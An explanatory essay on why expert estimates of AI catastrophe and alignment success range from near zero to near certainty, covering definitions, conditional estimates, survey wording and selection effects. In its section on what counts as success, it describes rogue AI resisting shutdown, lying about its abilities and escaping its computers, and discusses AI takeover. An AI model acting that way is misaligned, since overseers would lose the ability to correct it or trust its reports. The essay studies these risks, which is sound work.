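# Why expert estimates of alignment success span from near zero to near certainty

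## The range of estimates and the terms needed to read them

AI alignment is the problem of getting an artificial intelligence system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including in situations where nobody can check its work. Companies already train their models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and the models mostly do. Specialists disagree about whether these methods, or better ones found in time, will still work on systems far more capable than the people supervising them. Some think failure is almost certain and would kill everyone, while others think the current methods will be enough.

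Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, described the two ends of the range before surveying 111 AI experts. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, had put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 99%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, believed it was effectively zero.

Researchers who study the same models and think well of them can still disagree about whether later models will be aligned. In late 2025 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models were "pretty well aligned" but that he was still very worried about later ones. At about the same time Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, quit his job in the field.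 He told Transformer's reporters, for *No, alignment isn't solved*, that there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work because current strategies would be enough.

### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches skilled humans at most cognitive work, though authors set the threshold at different levels. Field asked respondents to imagine systems better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, a much higher bar than competence at an office job. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Near-human systems are about as capable as skilled people and produce work that people can still largely check.

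Alignment researchers care more about whether people can check a model's work than about any test score. If a person can read a record of what a model did and tell whether it misbehaved, developers can find the fault, change the training and try again. With a superintelligence, people may be unable to tell. Hubinger judged in 2025 that people could still understand what models were doing by reviewing it directly, even when the records were long. Such claims go out of date quickly, and by September 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was describing models as "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities", in an interview quoted in Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

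An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects or of its control over its own future. The term p(doom), short for "probability of doom", means a person's stated probability that AI causes such a catastrophe. Scribner notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) used the term more narrowly, for the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity. One person could consistently give a different probability for each of these outcomes.

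A crux is a question whose answer would substantially change someone's estimate. For example, Garriga-Alonso thinks alignment is easier than people expected because developers can fail at it many times, survive and learn from their mistakes. He thinks they can survive these failures because no single new model will give its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else. If he came to believe that one model could, he would lose his main reason for optimism. The good behavior of today's chatbots is not a crux between him and Hubinger, because they agree about that behavior but still disagree about how hard alignment is.

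### What individual researchers have said

Yampolskiy's figure has risen from the 99% that Field cites. Scribner gives it as 99.99%, and the headline on a June 2026 interview, VladTV's *AI Safety Expert Roman Yampolskiy*, put the chance of AI "wiping out humanity" at 99.9%. The implied chance of escape falls from one in 100 at the lowest figure to one in 10,000 at the highest. It is hard to imagine what evidence could distinguish between these figures, so the sensible reading is that Yampolskiy regards disaster as close to certain.

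Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the danger, states his view as a conditional. His 2025 book with Nate Soares is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" is superintelligence. Soares summarized the argument on the podcast Clearer Thinking with an analogy to human evolution, saying that an AI that mostly does what people want during training may not do so at all once it becomes more capable. The title includes no percentage, and someone could fully accept its claim and still have a modest p(doom) if they expect governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

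In September 2025 an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for his p(doom), a term he said he hated. He gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of their going "really, really well", as reported in Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). The two figures leave no probability for outcomes in between, so they are probably best read as a rough division of hopes and fears. In a Bloomberg interview in June 2026 he reaffirmed a range of 10–25%, this time for the collapse of civilisation, according to the summary published with the transcript, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). He also argued that Anthropic's conduct lowers the risk more than it raises it. In the same interview he said "25% is too high", as quoted in The AI Corner's *Dario Amodei's full picture*.

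Hubinger's latest statement is more exact. On 8 September 2026, backing a colleague who had resigned in alarm, he wrote that AI could kill all humans and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". He added in the same post, which Axios printed in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Unusually, his estimate has a definite outcome and deadline, but it gives only a lower bound on the probability.

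Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, gave no figure when he joined that company's board the next day. In a statement carried by Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he wrote that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and in that case most people could die. The statement attracted notice partly because of who made it. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) pointed out that Christiano had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and to be made safe, but now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. His warning resembles Yudkowsky's in form, but differs greatly in that its condition includes the state of alignment, so the prediction would no longer apply if alignment were more robust.

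Optimists give fewer numbers. Garriga-Alonso claims that present strategies will be enough but gives no percentage. Neither does LeCun, who now runs AMI Labs, in his latest remark. In a post that Scribner quotes, he called any estimate a wild guess and added that doom was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Field's "effectively zero" fairly describes LeCun's attitude, but his remark is a comparison, so the probability it implies depends on how likely the reader thinks nuclear war is.

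These figures are judgments, not measurements. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess", although he offers 10–20% himself. Axios observed that inside an AI laboratory, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. The difference between 10% and 20% should therefore not concern a reader much. The difference between LeCun and Yampolskiy still matters, because both are confident and at least one of them is badly wrong.

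### Chances of doom and chances of success

Few of these people have stated a probability that alignment will succeed. Most published figures are chances of catastrophe, and subtracting such a figure from 100% does not give the chance that alignment succeeds. A perfectly aligned system could still help a malicious owner design a biological weapon, and "doom" commonly covers that kind of disaster as well as AI that escapes control. Alignment could also fail without a catastrophe if developers caught the failure early or if nobody went on to build superintelligence. Amodei's 75% is therefore a chance that things go well for any reason, with or without successful alignment.

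Hubinger has given the closest thing to an estimate for alignment itself. In early 2024, he divided the risk of a model acquiring bad goals into three parts. He gave a 5–10% chance of catastrophe from pre-training alone, the stage at which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. He gave a 10–15% chance that later training by trial and reward would bring out a malicious character among the many a model can imitate. He gave his highest estimate, 20–25%, to the risk from training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, where money and influence help with almost any goal and a model might learn to pursue them as goals in themselves. By late 2025, he had lowered the pre-training figure to 1–5%, and he thought developers had not yet encountered the long-task problem in any serious form.

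If the three risks of 2024 were independent, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 32–43%. This is consistent with his later "more than 10%" for extinction, because the earlier figures have no ten-year deadline and a catastrophic alignment failure would not necessarily kill everyone.

Estimates also depend on what the estimator expects people to do. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, has written that the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with international coordination and heavy investment in safety. He told Transformer that the risk seemed "very elastic to how much people try". Two researchers could share his view of the technical problem and still publish very different numbers if one trusts governments more than the other.

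### Where the disagreement might come from

Four cruxes account for much of the argument about whether alignment will work.

- **Feedback from near-human systems.** Researchers dispute whether success with models whose work people can check says much about models whose work they cannot.
- **Sharp left turns.** A sharp left turn is a conjectured point at which an AI's capabilities generalise widely while its alignment does not, and people who expect one put little trust in a good record up to that point.
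- **Automated alignment research.** Many hope to hand the hardest problems to an AI that does alignment research at least as well as human specialists, which helps only if such an AI arrives early enough and its makers can trust what it produces.
- **Time.** Beliefs about when AGI or superintelligence will arrive, which the field calls timelines, settle how many attempts anyone expects to get.

The four depend on one another. Hubinger calls automating the research "a very good plan", but he worries that the automated researcher will itself need aligning and that a race between companies may leave it too little time to finish. He borrows a scale of difficulty from his colleague Chris Olah that runs from the steam engine, near the easy end, through the Apollo programme to the P versus NP problem, a notoriously hard question in theoretical computer science. He expects developers to manage if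 alignment only requires fixing visible misbehaviour, but he argues that the evidence so far does not rule out a problem as hard as Apollo. Garriga-Alonso thinks that much the same evidence mostly does rule it out.

The two sides may read it so differently because they have different evidence, different priors or different definitions.

Expert estimates differ partly because experts have seen different evidence. If that were the only reason, sharing the evidence would resolve the disagreement. Staff at AI companies work with models that the public has not seen, and Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote in September 2026 that the more senior employees are, the more concerned they are. Arguments can also serve as evidence for someone who has not heard them. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers describes the debate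 as having layers, with the objections that occur to everyone at the bottom, then the standard replies, then the replies to those. He admits that until recently his own reasons for being calm came from the bottom layer. But access to private information cannot explain the whole range, because Yampolskiy and Yudkowsky, the most pessimistic experts in it, work outside the companies, while LeCun, who is much less worried, spent years leading AI research at Meta.

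A prior is the probability a person gives to a claim before seeing a particular piece of evidence. Someone who thinks of alignment as ordinary engineering, where people build, break and repair things, has a high prior for success, while someone who starts from Soares's analogy with evolution has a much lower one. A reassuring experiment could make both of them more hopeful and still leave them far apart. We also can't tell which explanation is right from changes in people's views alone. Christiano grew more worried in 2026, while David Dalrymple of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency had become much less worried that January.

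Differing definitions would make part of the disagreement an illusion, because people answering different questions may not disagree. This explanation is the easiest of the three to examine because it requires no new facts about AI. Amodei's figure is for things going "really, really badly", Hubinger's is for the death of all humans within ten years, and Christiano's warning is about permanent loss of control. Comparing them on one scale requires first deciding what would count as success.

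## What counts as success

Alignment success can mean at least five things. The most ambitious is a general solution, a method that developers could apply to a superintelligence of any strength and expect to work. A more modest hope is that developers build a particular superintelligence that does what they intend, and that people get the benefits. Some researchers would settle for a trustworthy AI that takes over alignment research and aligns its own successors. Many published estimates concern only whether AI takes over the world, or only whether it kills everyone.

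The world could get some of these without the others. If governments banned superintelligence and enforced the ban, no superintelligence would take over or kill everyone, but nobody would have aligned one either. A careful laboratory could also find a general solution that a careless competitor ignores.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, has doubted that "solving the alignment problem" is a clear way to state the goal. He compared it to asking whether engineers will solve the problem of aiming a rocket at the moon before they launch the first one. He was interested in whether the rocket would get there. That is a separate question from how well researchers understand the problem, since a rocket can arrive even if its designers misunderstood part of it, or explode because someone skipped a check even if they understood it well. Shlegeris also suggested measuring the share of AI-controlled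 resources that ends up serving human purposes. Two people could agree that this share will be 70% and still disagree about whether alignment succeeded, because the measure has no natural threshold for success.

### Solving, handling and avoiding the problem

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, builds his definition from two goals, which he calls Safety and Benefits. Safety means avoiding a "loss of control", in which rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet and humans lose their power or their lives. An AI has gone rogue when it seeks power in ways neither its user nor its designer intended, for example by resisting shutdown, lying about its abilities or trying to escape the computers it runs on. The rogue AIs would not need to work together. Humans became the dominant species without any one group organising it, and Carlsmith thinks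 AIs could do the same, much faster.

The benefits goal is met when some people gain access to the main things a superintelligence could do for them, such as curing diseases, even if they use that access badly or not at all. A totalitarian government would still meet this goal if it could cure cancer with its superintelligence but chose to spy on its citizens instead.

In Carlsmith's terms, people fail at alignment if they lose control. They solve it if they achieve both goals, build superintelligent agents, and learn to get the agents' best work safely. He also describes two other outcomes. People avoid the problem if they never build such agents. Nobody had built them when he wrote in early 2025. People handle the problem if they build the agents without losing control but can use them safely only for limited tasks, such as mathematical research. They might still get most of the benefits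 by other means, perhaps from many fast AIs that are only somewhat more capable than people.

Solving alignment and failing at it can therefore both be unlikely. Someone who expects governments to prevent superintelligence permanently should give a low probability to both. If a newspaper reported only the chance of a solution, that person would look like a pessimist.

Carlsmith's standard for a solution is also lower than the phrase suggests. It is only that people can safely get useful work from the AI, which they might manage partly by limiting what it can do. The AI does not have to share human values completely. The methods need not keep working up to the most powerful AI that physics allows, or let a careful developer keep pace with a reckless one indefinitely. Nor does the world have to stay safe for even the next few decades, since one company might solve the problem for its own superintelligence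 while another company's rogue AI is already loose.

That last point rests on a disagreement about how a superintelligence would behave. On an older view, nobody could contain or correct one, it would pursue its goals to the extreme, and the result would be worthless unless those goals were exactly right. Anyone who believes this has to insist on complete alignment, because they think nothing less would keep people safe. Carlsmith does not assume any of this, and he thinks that shutdown switches, restrictions on an AI's options and simple rules such as "don't lie" could all help. Researchers on either side will define success differently because they expect different things to happen, so agreeing on vocabulary would not resolve their disagreement.

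Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, has a nearer target. *Alignment is not solved* argues that his field's job is to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they trust to do it well. Leike expects such a model to work out how to align superintelligence if people could have done so. He was more optimistic than he had ever been because he thought this target was close. But he also called the alignment of superintelligence itself an unsolved problem that "might end up being extremely difficult", which is much the same as Hubinger's view. Treating his optimism as a forecast about superintelligence would overstate the confidence he expressed.

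Carlsmith has some sympathy for this approach. The benefit he cares about most is safe help with the transition to advanced AI, including designing the next generation of systems. He accepts that the AI helpers might report that they cannot find a safe way to go further, but he says humans would not have done better by themselves in that case. A person's estimate of the chance of getting a trustworthy AI researcher should therefore be higher than their estimate of the chance that its successors turn out well. The size of the gap depends on how much they doubt that the researcher will align its successors.

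### Deadlines, conditions and misuse

People forecasting the same event may use different deadlines. A later deadline can only raise the chance of a catastrophe, and some forecasters who differ widely about the risk by 2100 nearly agree about the risk over the next 1,000 years. A deadline can also depend on when powerful AI arrives. In 2023 Christiano published guesses about what would happen within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Someone who thinks such AI is 50 years away could agree with all of them and still put the risk over the next decade at almost zero.

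Many estimates, like the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, apply only if something else happens first. Others assume that alignment research makes no further progress. Yudkowsky's best-known list of reasons for pessimism, *AGI Ruin* (2022), is about the techniques that people have or are on course to get. He wrote that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, but he argues that they won't have the textbook and will get only one try.

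Many estimates also depend on political will. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% in the most favourable scenario and 75% in one where almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. In 2023, Christiano similarly guessed that AI systems built by humans had a 15% chance of taking over, assuming realistic efforts to prevent it, and about a 50% chance if nobody made any effort. He also warned that "no effort" is hard to define, since companies would want to fix a badly behaved product even if no law made them.

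"Doom" commonly covers misuse, but Carlsmith leaves it out of his definition. If a doomsday cult tells an AI to destroy the world and it obeys, the AI has not gone rogue, because its user intended the result. The same is true of an AI general that invades a neighbouring country on a dictator's orders, though it would count as rogue if it later refused to give back control of the army. Carlsmith also leaves out cases in which people freely hand power to AIs and later regret it.

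Misuse and other non-alignment risks can make up a large part of an estimate. Christiano's 2023 guesses included a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Of that, 22 points were for AI takeover, 9 were for most people dying in other ways, such as a more destructive war, and 15 were for other mistakes during a period of rapid change, such as creating a permanent dystopia. He put the chance that most humans would die because of a takeover at 11%. A journalist could have accurately reported his probability of an AI disaster as 46%, 22% or 11%. He has become more worried since then, so the figures are useful here for comparing these outcomes, not as his current view.

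### Converting one estimate into another

For catastrophes that come from misalignment, a short formula connects the different kinds of estimate:

P(misalignment catastrophe) = P(built) × P(misaligned, given built) × P(catastrophe, given built and misaligned)

"Built" means that somebody builds superintelligence before the chosen deadline. The last factor accounts for the fact that not every misaligned system would cause a catastrophe. The formula leaves out misuse, which has to be added separately. It is exact only if each probability is estimated under its stated conditions. A common mistake would be to count the chance of arrival twice, by multiplying it by an estimate of misalignment that already allows for superintelligence never arriving.

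Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, had put the existential risk from AI over the next century at 10%, and his reasoning illustrates the formula. In an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he explained that he gave a 50% chance that something more intelligent than humanity would be created in that time, and a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future. Multiplying the two gives 10%. His 20% combines the last two factors of the formula.

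In July 2026 Ord told Wiblin that his median date for transformative AI was 2038. He meant AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that at least doubled the speed of scientific progress. This definition differs from the one he used in 2020, but a median of 2038 gives such AI an even chance of arriving within 12 years, and so presumably a much better than even chance within a century. If the first factor rose to 90% and the second stayed at 20%, the total would be 18%. Ord has not necessarily made that revision, and the moratorium on superintelligence that he supports would lower the total again. Still, his overall estimate could nearly double without his learning anything about how hard alignment is.

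Ana, an invented researcher, thinks there is an 80% chance that somebody builds superintelligence this century. If that happens, she gives a 40% chance that it is fully aligned, a 35% chance that its alignment is flawed but people survive and keep control, and a 25% chance of a catastrophe. She thinks one in five such catastrophes would kill everyone.

In the formula, Ana's chance of misalignment given that superintelligence exists is 60%, the sum of the flawed and catastrophic cases. Her chance of catastrophe given misalignment is 25 out of 60, or about 42%. Multiplying 80%, 60% and 42% gives a 20% chance of a misalignment catastrophe, and a fifth of that is a 4% chance of extinction. Her chance of "success" depends on what the interviewer means by the word.

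| What "success" means | Calculation | Ana's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds superintelligence and fully aligns it | 80% × 40% | 32% |
| Superintelligence is fully aligned, if somebody builds it | 40% | 40% |
| Misaligned AI causes no catastrophe | 100% − 20% | 80% |
| Misaligned AI does not kill everyone | 100% − 4% | 96% |

Ana holds the same beliefs in every row, but at 32% she sounds as if she expects failure, and at 96% as if she thinks the worry is overblown. The 80% in the third row combines 32 points for full alignment, 28 for flawed systems that people survive, and 20 for a century in which nobody builds superintelligence. If she assumed that somebody will build it, her estimate of the chance of avoiding catastrophe would fall to 75%.

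Counting misuse as failure would lower the figure again. Suppose Ana thinks that in one in eight futures with a fully aligned superintelligence, its owner uses it to cause a catastrophe. That lowers the third row by 4 points, to 76%, even if she trusts the engineers completely.

People can also give the same headline figure and still disagree. Suppose Ben is certain that somebody will build superintelligence this century, and gives an 80% chance that it will be fully aligned and a 20% chance that it will be catastrophic. He and Ana then both give an 80% chance of avoiding a misalignment catastrophe. But if somebody builds superintelligence, Ben thinks full alignment is twice as likely as Ana does. If both learned that the first superintelligence was slightly misaligned, Ben would expect a catastrophe, while Ana would still think people had a better than even chance of avoiding one.

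### Gaps that shrink and gaps that stay

The published figures rarely come with enough detail to convert them properly, but some comparisons are possible. Extinction and takeover are the easiest to confuse. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, the chance of human extinction would be about 25%, and that on average about half of the people alive would die. He reasons that keeping humans alive would take less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, so even a slight preference for keeping them alive might be enough for them to do it. AIs might still kill many people to win or keep power. Someone who accepts the 25% estimate could therefore report either a 40% chance of takeover or a 10% chance of extinction and be making the same forecast.

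This can change who seems more worried. Hubinger's chance of "more than 10%" that AI kills all humans within a decade looks milder than Amodei's 25% for things going "really, really badly". But if all of Hubinger's risk came through takeover and he accepted Greenblatt's ratio, his figure would imply a takeover risk above 40%, making him the more worried of the two. If he thinks takeover almost always kills everyone, his figure implies a takeover risk of little more than 10%. Matching definitions could therefore bring the two men's estimates closer together or move them further apart, and we can't tell which from what they have published.

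The ratio is also disputed. Greenblatt thought it about 85% likely that AIs in control would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. A commenter who followed the same argument put the likelihood at no more than 10–15%. Greenblatt also rejects the view, close to that of Yudkowsky and Soares, that everyone would almost certainly die after a takeover. They are all talking about an AI takeover but disagree about what it would be like.

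Part of the gap between Ord and the most pessimistic authors comes from the conditions attached to their estimates. Ord's 10% estimate in 2020 was unconditional. His estimate was 20% if somebody builds superintelligence, which is the condition Yudkowsky and Soares use, but that is still far below the near-certainty in their book's title. The 20% also covered any way of losing humanity's potential, so his estimate of the chance that everyone dies can only have been the same or lower.

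Low estimates are harder to interpret. According to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, put the existential risk from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 0.4%. Someone might give such a number because they doubt that AI capable enough to be dangerous will exist by 2070, because they are confident it will behave, or because they are confident people could stop it if it didn't. Only the last two reasons imply optimism about the outcome once superintelligence exists. If the first factor in the formula is small enough, the final estimate will be close to zero whatever the person believes about alignment.

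Forecasting tournaments avoid much of this confusion by giving everyone the same written question. The same page reports on one that compared experts with superforecasters, who are generalists with top records on short-range questions. The median expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe, defined as the death of at least 10% of the population within five years, and the median superforecaster gave 2%. For human extinction, the figures were 3% and 0.4%. Changing the outcome from catastrophe to extinction divided the experts' figure by four and the superforecasters' by five, but the experts' figure was six to eight times the superforecasters' under either definition.

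A factor of four or five is also too small to explain the whole range. If someone's 1% were for extinction alone, multiplying it by five to cover other catastrophes would give 5%, still far from Yampolskiy's 99.9%. Yampolskiy's figure is for the narrowest event, the end of humanity, so a broader definition could only bring it closer to 100%.

Yudkowsky's views are the strongest evidence that the disagreement isn't mostly about words, because he is extremely pessimistic even though his standard for success is very low. He wrote in *AGI Ruin* that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". He would accept a powerful AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Carlsmith would count many of the outcomes that satisfy Yudkowsky as failures, so Yudkowsky should be even more pessimistic by Carlsmith's standard of safety.

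Yudkowsky is stricter than Carlsmith in one respect. He requires the AGI to be powerful enough to carry out what he calls a pivotal act, something that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He adds this requirement because he thinks a weak, safe AI would leave some other developer free to build a deadly one within months or a few years. People who reject the requirement are usually disputing his view of the competition between developers, and a shared definition would not change their minds or his.

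Christiano ran into the same limit in 2023. One reader of his guesses put the chance of disaster at 95% or more if governments and companies failed to respond effectively. Christiano's nearest equivalent was his 50% for a world that makes no effort, which was much closer to the reader's figure than the 22% he had published. The two conditions still differed slightly, because the reader assumed that whatever people tried would be insufficient, which makes disaster more likely almost by definition. Even so, Christiano thought that most of the gap between 50% and 95% was a real disagreement. He felt he had very little idea how serious a problem takeover would be, and he had not yet heard an argument that persuaded him it was the strong default.

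## Who is asked, and how the question is worded

Groups of experts differ in their estimates, as individuals do. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risks, asked attendees how likely "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment" was before 2100. The 59 people who let the organisers publish their answers gave a median estimate of 25% and a mean of 34%.

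AI researchers in general give lower figures. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people in autumn 2023 who had published at leading AI conferences or journals. One question closely matched the summit's but had a deadline 100 years away. The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 14.4% (*The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025). The safety leaders' median is therefore five times the researchers', but their mean is less than two and a half times the researchers', because a minority of researchers gave very high numbers. The two groups' answers also overlap. A quarter of the safety leaders gave 14% or less, while 38–51% of the researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of something as bad as extinction.

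Some of the gap may be due to timing, since the surveys were more than two years apart. AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey, had run earlier rounds in 2016 and 2022, and the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was at least 5% each time. It ran another round in 2024 but had not published the results as of October 2025, according to its *FAQ*. Researchers may have become more worried since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, but a researcher could favour that whether they put the risk at 2% or 50%.

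Researchers look much less worried when the question is open-ended. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a mid-2024 survey that asked AI researchers to name their biggest worry. Of about 3,700 who answered, only 3% named existential risk and 4% alignment and control, while 11% named malicious use. The paper presents this as a corrective to the attention that long-term risks receive. But the result is compatible with a median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction, because a person can believe that figure and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening.

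The two teams have criticised each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. AI Impacts replies that its own response rate was 15% and theirs was only 4%. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which corresponds to the 7,595 people who started the survey out of about 99,500 invited. The 4% figure corresponds to the 4,260 responses used in the final analysis.

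### How people end up in each group

Safety leaders may be more worried because they have studied the danger more closely. But worried people are also more likely to choose safety work, so the two groups would differ even if nobody learned anything from it.

Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 students think AI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the other 800 think the chance is 5%. Half of the worried students go into safety research, along with 16 of the others. The average estimate will then be 35% among the safety researchers and 9% among everyone else, even though nobody has changed their mind. So the gap alone can't show that studying safety makes people more worried. The worried students may still be right, and may have chosen their careers because they understood a good argument sooner.

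Audiences select themselves in the same way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an event at Harvard University where the organisers asked attendees a slightly modified question from the 2023 survey. The attendees' mean estimate before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the AI researchers. The paper attributes the difference partly to self-selection, and partly to the changed wording, the answer format and the time between the surveys.

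People's opinions also affect whether they stay in their field or company. Garriga-Alonso quit safety work because he thought current methods would be enough, and Hubinger's colleague resigned from Anthropic in alarm. When optimists leave safety research and pessimists leave AI companies, the gap between safety researchers and the people who build AI widens, even if everyone who stays keeps the same opinion.

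Safety researchers differ among themselves too. In an older survey of 44 of them, *Existential risk from AI survey results*, people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, gave much higher estimates of the risk than the rest. A survey's average can therefore depend on how many people it includes from each organisation. Critics of the 2026 summit complained that its organisers had invited people partly because they already agreed with one another, and had given them memos by prominent members of the same circle. One defender of the summit's survey accepted that the guests leaned towards certain views, but thought many had answered before reading the memos.

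A job can also change what someone believes. Employees of an AI company often own shares in it, which gives them a reason to doubt that its products could kill everyone. Safety researchers have grants and reputations that depend on the danger being real. Both groups work with colleagues who share many of their assumptions. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth in AI than staff at the leading companies. This may be because the staff see new models early, or because they work among people who expect rapid progress.

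Some of the people building AI are worried about its risks. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI will advance faster than people can understand or control it. But the signatories also selected themselves, and the statement gives no probability, so it can't replace a survey of all employees.

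News coverage probably adds another selection effect, since dramatic estimates are more likely to be repeated than dull ones. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects some of the figures that circulated in autumn 2026. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, with no deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, but only if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

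AI Impacts took more care than most to keep worried people from dominating its survey. Its invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk, and it paid people to take part. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of AI smarter than humans gave the same median risk as everyone else, 5%. This is good evidence that safety campaigners did not produce the result, but many of the answers came from people who had hardly considered the subject.

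Selection can explain much of the gap between group averages, but it can't explain why people within a group disagree. The safety leaders' answers ranged from 5% to 95%, although they all attended the same meeting. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) reports that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, estimates of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 ranged from 0% to about 75% in nearly every group.

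### How the wording changes the answer

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran that tournament, found a far larger effect when it changed the format of a question. When it asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. The median fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller, when it asked for the answer in the form "1 in X" and gave examples of rare events such as being killed by lightning.

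Neither format is clearly better. A request for a percentage may lead people to choose a whole number between 0 and 100, while a list of rare events may lead them to think of extinction as another rare event. AI Impacts doubts that its respondents meant a tiny probability when they wrote 5%. Someone who believed the risk was 0.0001% and felt obliged to give a whole number would more naturally write 0% or 1%. AI Impacts adds that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher estimates, but this is weaker evidence, because worried people are more likely to have thought a lot about it.

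Less obvious changes in wording also affect the answers. In the 2023 survey, some researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated when they would be able to do every occupation. The forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify.

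The questions about extinction had a similar problem. AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions. The median estimate was 5% for a catastrophe caused by advances in AI, but 10% for one caused by "human inability to control" advanced AI. Any catastrophe of the second kind is also one of the first, so the second cannot be more likely. Different people answered each version, so no individual was inconsistent. But because the groups were random, the most likely explanation is that naming a particular cause made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

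Experts can interpret even the same words differently. One safety leader who answered the summit's question put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another would not count disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future. The meaning of "catastrophic" can vary just as much. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nothing changed. Its examples of catastrophic outcomes were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A single severe hurricane can cause financial losses that large, so we can infer very little about extinction from these results.

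A question can also contain part of its answer. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, computer scientist Thomas Dietterich said that many of the AI Impacts questions came from the perspective of people who already feared AI. For some questions, respondents had to suppose that somebody would eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task. Those who doubted this had to estimate the risk in a future they did not expect, so their answers could make them look more worried than they were.

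### A percentage that was not a probability

In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a result from a panel of experts that it surveys repeatedly. *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reported that the average expert thought there was a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, in which AI would outcompete any human software engineer and write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. Although the 23% figure looked like a probability, it was not one.

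The institute had actually asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of progress. After criticism from the pseudonymous blogger titotal and another forum user, it corrected the report's wording without changing the number. The report now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panellists to choose "rapid".

The two quantities can be very different. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it mistakenly if it doesn't. On average, she should expect this share of the votes:

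23% × 90% + 77% × 20% ≈ 36%

This is also her best answer under the institute's scoring rule, which penalises the square of the error. Under a rule that penalised the size of the error, her best answer would be 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case. If her views about the panel were the same but she had answered 23% under the institute's rule, that would imply she gave rapid progress only about a 4% chance.

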